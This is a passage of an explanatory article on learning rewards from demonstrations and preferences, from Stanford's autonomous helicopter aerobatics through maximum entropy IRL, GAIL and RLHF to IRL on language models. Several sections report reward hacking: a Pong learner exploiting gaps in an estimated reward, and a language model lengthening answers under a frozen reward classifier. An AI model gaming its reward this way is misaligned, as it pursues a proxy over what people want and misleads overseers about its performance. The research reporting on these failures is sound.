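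The reward was a penalty for leaving the inferred trajectory. Abbeel and colleagues described the method under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations", yet they also contrasted it with IRL, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". Both descriptions can be right, as the 2003 hover formula shows. Its position terms have the form $\alpha(x-x^*)^2$. The demonstrations change the reward by supplying a new target $x^*$ for every instant, but the engineers still set the weights α, which the 2004 algorithm would search for.

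By 2010 the weights had become much easier to choose, and a fairly wide range of them worked. According to Abbeel and colleagues, this was likely because the helicopter could fly the inferred trajectory almost exactly, so all the errors could be small at the same time, as in a hover.

### From tic-tocs to chaos

The first airshow was a continuous sequence of loops, stall-turns, flips, rolls and other maneuvers. The helicopter's first autonomous flight of this airshow had an RMS position error of 3.29 meters. Adding flight data to the model cut the error to 1.75 meters. During rolls in place, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters for the 2006 controller. The group had changed both the target trajectory and the dynamics model since 2006, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

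The tic-toc is better evidence for the learned trajectory. In this maneuver, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The group's many attempts to fly it with a hand-written trajectory all failed, but the helicopter flew it on the first attempt with a learned one.

The group also landed a helicopter without engine power in 25 out of 25 attempts, with no damage. The engine was idling but disconnected from the rotor. In such a landing, called autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning as the helicopter descends. Close to the ground, the helicopter pitches back to slow down, then uses the remaining rotor speed to settle gently.

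For this braking phase, the group took the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down. The pilot liked to arrive fast because he could judge his height well and turn forward speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer measured height less accurately than the pilot but rotor speed more accurately, so a slower approach was safer for it.

In "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic maneuver, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning around its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees a second. The pilot demonstrated only the flips. The team rewrote the dynamics model to describe the tilt of the rotor but not the direction of the nose. The controller could then follow a flip while the body turned underneath the rotor, and the team set the spin rate to 320 degrees a second. At that rate the body turns 16 degrees between control updates, so the program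 rotated its commands by half that angle to compensate.

### How the machine outflew its teacher

Stanford lists Mark Diel as the project's pilot in 2003, Benedict Tse until November 2006, and then Garett Oku, who also built the later helicopters. Abbeel and Adam Coates led the aerobatics work as Ng's graduate students, along with Timothy Hunter and Morgan Quigley. Oku agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

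This was possible because Oku's mistakes differed from one flight to the next. The inference removes much of that variation, and the loops in the inferred trajectory are rounder than the ones he flew. The controller then follows the path more consistently than a person can. The 2004 guarantee is relative to the expert's actual performance, whereas the target here is what the expert was trying to do. A mistake that Oku made in every demonstration would probably remain in the inferred trajectory unless an engineer's advice corrected it.

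The evidence that the computer flew better than Oku is reasonable but not independent. Measuring how closely each flight follows the inferred trajectory favors the computer, because Oku was not trying to follow that exact path. The papers report no scores from outside judges, and their main numerical comparison is with the group's own earlier controllers. Eric Feron of Georgia Tech, who had worked on autonomous helicopters at MIT, gave an outside opinion in *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a university news release. He called the range of maneuvers "by far the largest" in the field.

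Satellite positioning needs an antenna that points at the sky, so the group tracked aerobatic flights with two or more cameras on the ground. The cameras were accurate to about 25 centimeters at 40 meters, and the helicopter had to stay in their view. Abbeel and colleagues offered no formal guarantee that the system could handle changes in the helicopter's mass, its engine or the air density. They judged it nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most maneuvers, based on many successful flights and simulations.

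### Racing and aerobatic drones in 2025 and 2026

The leading autonomous racing drones now learn in simulation from hand-written rewards. In April 2025 a quadrotor from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the drone's best time for two laps as 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout results was 19.14 seconds. A small neural network on board sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Unlike the Stanford helicopters, the drone needs no cameras on the ground.

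The Delft team trained the network by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The simulator randomly varied the drone's physical properties, most of them by 40 percent or more, so that the network would also work on the real drone. The reward included terms for making progress, passing through gates, keeping them in view and not crashing, and the team adjusted the weights of these terms from one network to the next. Racing suits this approach because the fastest time wins. Even so, *SkyDreamer* (2025), which describes a drone that races directly from camera images, points out that rewarding a drone for looking at the gates introduces a human bias.

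Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to aerobatics. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drone that flew repeatedly through a moving gate while upside down. *AcroRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to quadrotors that can reverse their thrust. The Stanford helicopters could also do this, by changing the angle of their blades.

Style is still hard to put into a formula. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found that hand-written rewards for aerobatics agreed with human judgments between two flights only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They instead trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of flights, which a person can make without being able to fly, and used it to teach a real 220-gram quadrotor to fly continuous loops. In simulation, their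 method reached 88.4 percent of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward. But performance here was measured by the hand-written reward, so the result doesn't show which policy people would rather watch.

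## Learning rewards from people after 2004

The 2004 algorithm requires an expert who can do the task and an engineer who can name the features that matter. Even with both, it doesn't determine what the expert wants. Later researchers worked on each of these problems, and by the early 2020s developers were routinely using learned rewards to train language models.

### Choosing among the explanations

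Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the 2004 approach is ambiguous. Many rewards, including zero everywhere, make the same policy optimal, and many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng could accept any of these mixtures because their guarantee covers them all, but predicting which road a driver will take next requires choosing one.

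Suppose an expert averages 0.5 of feature A and 0.3 of feature B, and four paths are available, with (A, B) totals of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Taking these paths 20, 50, 30 and 0 percent of the time matches the expert's averages, and so does taking them 50, 20, 0 and 30 percent of the time. In the first mixture A and B never occur together, and in the second B never occurs without A, but the expert's averages are not evidence for either pattern.

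Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most even spread that still matches the expert's averages. In this example it is 35, 35, 15 and 15 percent. When every action has a certain outcome, the rule gives each path ζ the probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the path's feature totals, θ is the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. When outcomes are partly random, the exact distribution is usually too hard to compute. The team then multiplies the formula by the probabilities of the outcomes, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behavior.

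To find the weights θ, a program compares the expert's average for each feature with the average the model predicts. It raises the feature's weight if the expert's is higher and lowers it if the expert's is lower, until the averages match. The projection version of the 2004 algorithm used such differences directly as the reward weights. Here they only adjust the weights, which settle as the differences shrink.

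The formula also makes an expert's mistakes informative. In the earlier example, the expert who always corrects towards a target instead of idling shows only that being on target is no worse than being off it. Under the exponential formula, an expert who corrects 73 percent of the time values being on target one unit more than being off it, and one who corrects 99 percent of the time values it 4.6 units more. These figures depend on the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer. If the expert never makes a mistake, the estimated difference grows without limit unless the designer constrains it.

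Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their starting points and destinations.

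| Method | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90 percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores clearly better than the alternatives. The turn-by-turn model applies an exponential formula to each choice of road instead of to whole routes, which can distort the probabilities. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first road, this model gives those two a probability of 25 percent each and the other route 50 percent. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

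The improvement over the turn-by-turn model is statistically significant but only one or two points. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore comes from learning drivers' preferences, whichever formula is used. The team did not include the 2004 algorithm in the comparison.

### The reward as a classifier

In the blog post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared the 2004 algorithm with his own proposal for training AI by imitation. He observed that the step that finds a reward trains a classifier. Its weights separate the expert from every policy the learner has tried, so behavior that scores high looks like the expert's. The reinforcement learning step then searches for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. The two steps are opposing sides of a game, and the classifier has to be trained on the learner's earlier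 policies as well as the latest one, or the game could cycle.

Christiano also explains how the method can fail when the learner can't do everything the expert does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner never manages to do. Collecting stars is then the surest sign that the player is human, so the reward favors stars, and the learner may try to collect them while scoring few points. Christiano suggests that the person demonstrate the game again without collecting stars and retrain the classifier.

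If the expert's real reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner can match every feature and still behave differently from the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) removed the need for hand-picked features by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's. They built on the 2004 paper and showed that the 2004 paper's rewards are a special case in their framework.

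Their method instead compares how often the learner and the expert take each action in each state. Matching these frequencies exactly would be a mistake, because a few recordings leave out most of the states and actions that the expert might reasonably visit. Ho and Ermon therefore train a neural network $D$ to estimate the probability that a given state and action came from the learner. The network adjusts $D$ to increase

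$$E_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

while the learner's policy π changes to decrease it, treating $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost. For the best possible $D$, this quantity is, up to a constant, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It reaches its minimum only when learner and expert behave identically.

Ho and Ermon alternate small updates to the classifier and the policy, so they don't have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Their method needs no dynamics model, but the learner needs a lot of practice, about as much as learning the task from the true reward would take.

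They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained on known rewards. On a humanoid robot, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. Matching features with the 2004 class of rewards worked well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations than their method on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

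This approach produces a policy but no reward that could be reused on a heavier helicopter, so it loses part of the appeal of learning rewards. When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere and no longer favors any action.

### Learning from comparisons

People can judge some tasks that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned rewards from such judgments. Their system runs three processes at once:

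1. The learner practices and adjusts its policy to earn more of the currently estimated reward.
2. The system shows a person two clips of the learner's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one or calls them equal.
3. A neural network adjusts the estimated reward $\hat r$ to fit all the choices so far.

To connect rewards to choices, they assume that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

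$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give 50 percent, a lead of one unit gives 73 percent, and a lead of three gives 95 percent. Only the difference counts, as with Elo ratings in chess. The team also allows for a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious.

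With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and on one game the learner never got past the first level. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, though the researchers judged those clips themselves.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, the learner sometimes exploited gaps in the estimated reward. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and so played very long rallies.

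The formula is the same as the maximum entropy formula with only two paths to choose from. But Christiano and colleagues took it from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and they cite neither Ziebart's work nor the 2004 paper. They do cite Ho and Ermon, and they cite Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms as a way to learn rewards when demonstrations exist. For their basic approach, they credit earlier work on learning from preferences by Riad Akrour and colleagues, which used hand-coded features. The 2017 method is therefore not a version of the 2004 algorithm, though the two share a problem. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, the goal is to learn a hidden human reward, as in IRL, but from preferences instead of a person's policy.

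Later work on learning rewards is linked to the 2004 paper more by people than by citations. Abbeel supervised John Schulman and co-wrote "Trust Region Policy Optimization" with him. Ho and Ermon used that paper's method to update their policies, and Christiano and colleagues used it for their robots. Abbeel also supervised Chelsea Finn and worked with her on guided cost learning, a 2016 form of IRL that can use neural networks as cost functions.

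Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the comparison method to language models. Developers usually first fine-tune a model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train a reward model on people's choices between two whole answers, rather than two video clips. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while penalizing large departures from the fine-tuned model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) cites the main steps after 2017: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained them to summarize in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues trained them to follow instructions in 2022. Finn and Ermon later helped develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

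### Can behavior reveal what people value?

Every method so far assumes something about how people make mistakes. The maximum entropy formula, for example, treats errors as random and makes errors that lose more reward less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of observed behavior can justify such an assumption.

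They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only $\pi$, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same $\pi$. A pilot who holds a steady hover may want to hover and be good at it. The pilot may also want nothing and hover out of habit, or want to crash but always choose the actions least likely to cause a crash. Any reward fits any behavior, given a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behavior. Watching the pilot for longer doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behavior.

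Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the pilot who wants nothing or the pilot who wants to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the pilot who wants nothing is barely longer than one for the behavior itself, and no pair can have a much shorter program, because every pair generates the behavior. Reversing both the reward and the planner, which gives the pilot who wants to crash, also adds almost nothing to the length.

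They conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify each human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person.

A strong reply to this conjecture is that human behavior is itself complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well contain something like goals and flawed planning. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex doesn't show that anything simpler generates the same behavior. Similar reasoning would also count against physics, since a single "law" that lists every event in history fits all the data, yet physicists still find useful laws.

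The reply works less well against the reversed reward. A program that minimizes a function can be as short as one that maximizes it, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person who pursues a goal from one who perfectly defeats it. Some assumption has to come from outside the data. Even the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than chance would allow rules out the reversal. But it doesn't settle whether a smoker who keeps lighting up wants to smoke or is failing to quit.

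Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions, which they call normative, may be enough. The Stanford helicopter group had in effect made one when it treated whatever varied between the pilot's flights as error and whatever repeated as intended. The 2004 guarantee doesn't depend on such an assumption, because a learner that matches the expert copies the expert's errors along with the goals. The problem of telling errors from goals arises when a machine is supposed to serve people's goals better than they do themselves.

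*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, objected to having a robot adopt a person's reward as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. The paper describes a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot about the reward and the robot a reason to learn.

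In this game, an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach the robot. In one example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, an expert would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behavior would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

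The same calculation shows that the mixed demonstration is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). In simulations with 500 random rewards, the robot also estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues presented their comparison method as an instance of this game in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

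Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to the game, since the robot still needs a model of how the human's goals lead to actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger games solvable and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. This allows a more realistic model of the human, though someone still has to supply that model.

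### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is behavioral cloning applied to text, where each action is the next token (a word or word fragment). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length, because early errors lead to later ones. IRL could avoid this by training the model on its own attempts, but requires solving one optimization problem inside another. However, *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the usual fine-tuning objective is equivalent to a form of IRL, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward.

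Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions. They trained a classifier to separate good reasoning from bad and used its score as the reward. The good examples were the expert solutions and the model's own attempts that reached the same answer. The bad examples were expert solutions with errors inserted and the model's attempts that reached a different answer.

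Across three models and three sets of questions, this method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases when the reward was based only on the end of each solution. The gains were large on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where one model scored 85.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent after fine-tuning. The other four gains were under two points, within the margin of error. Rewarding every token was less stable and cut the same model's GSM8K score to 38.4 percent. The classifier's labels depended on whether final answers agreed, so the method is best suited to questions with a definite answer.

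Wiliński and colleagues' method is closer to the 2004 algorithm, because a person chooses the features. They describe each answer by eight numbers, which include scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and measure its length and mix of topics. A simple classifier learns which combinations of these numbers distinguish the demonstrations from the model's answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise the classifier's score. They used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and had another language model compare the results with the original model's answers. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned model won 79.0 percent of the comparisons. Adding DPO raised this to 82.0 percent, and adding the learned reward instead raised it to 85.8 percent. On a second model, however, simply rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9 percent, compared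 with 61.8 percent for the learned reward.

Because the features have names, the researchers could see how a reward went wrong. When they trained the classifier once and froze it, it gave length a positive weight. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate fell to 58.1 percent. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept the average near 648 tokens. The 2004 loop has a similar safeguard because it also updates the reward after each new policy. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people.
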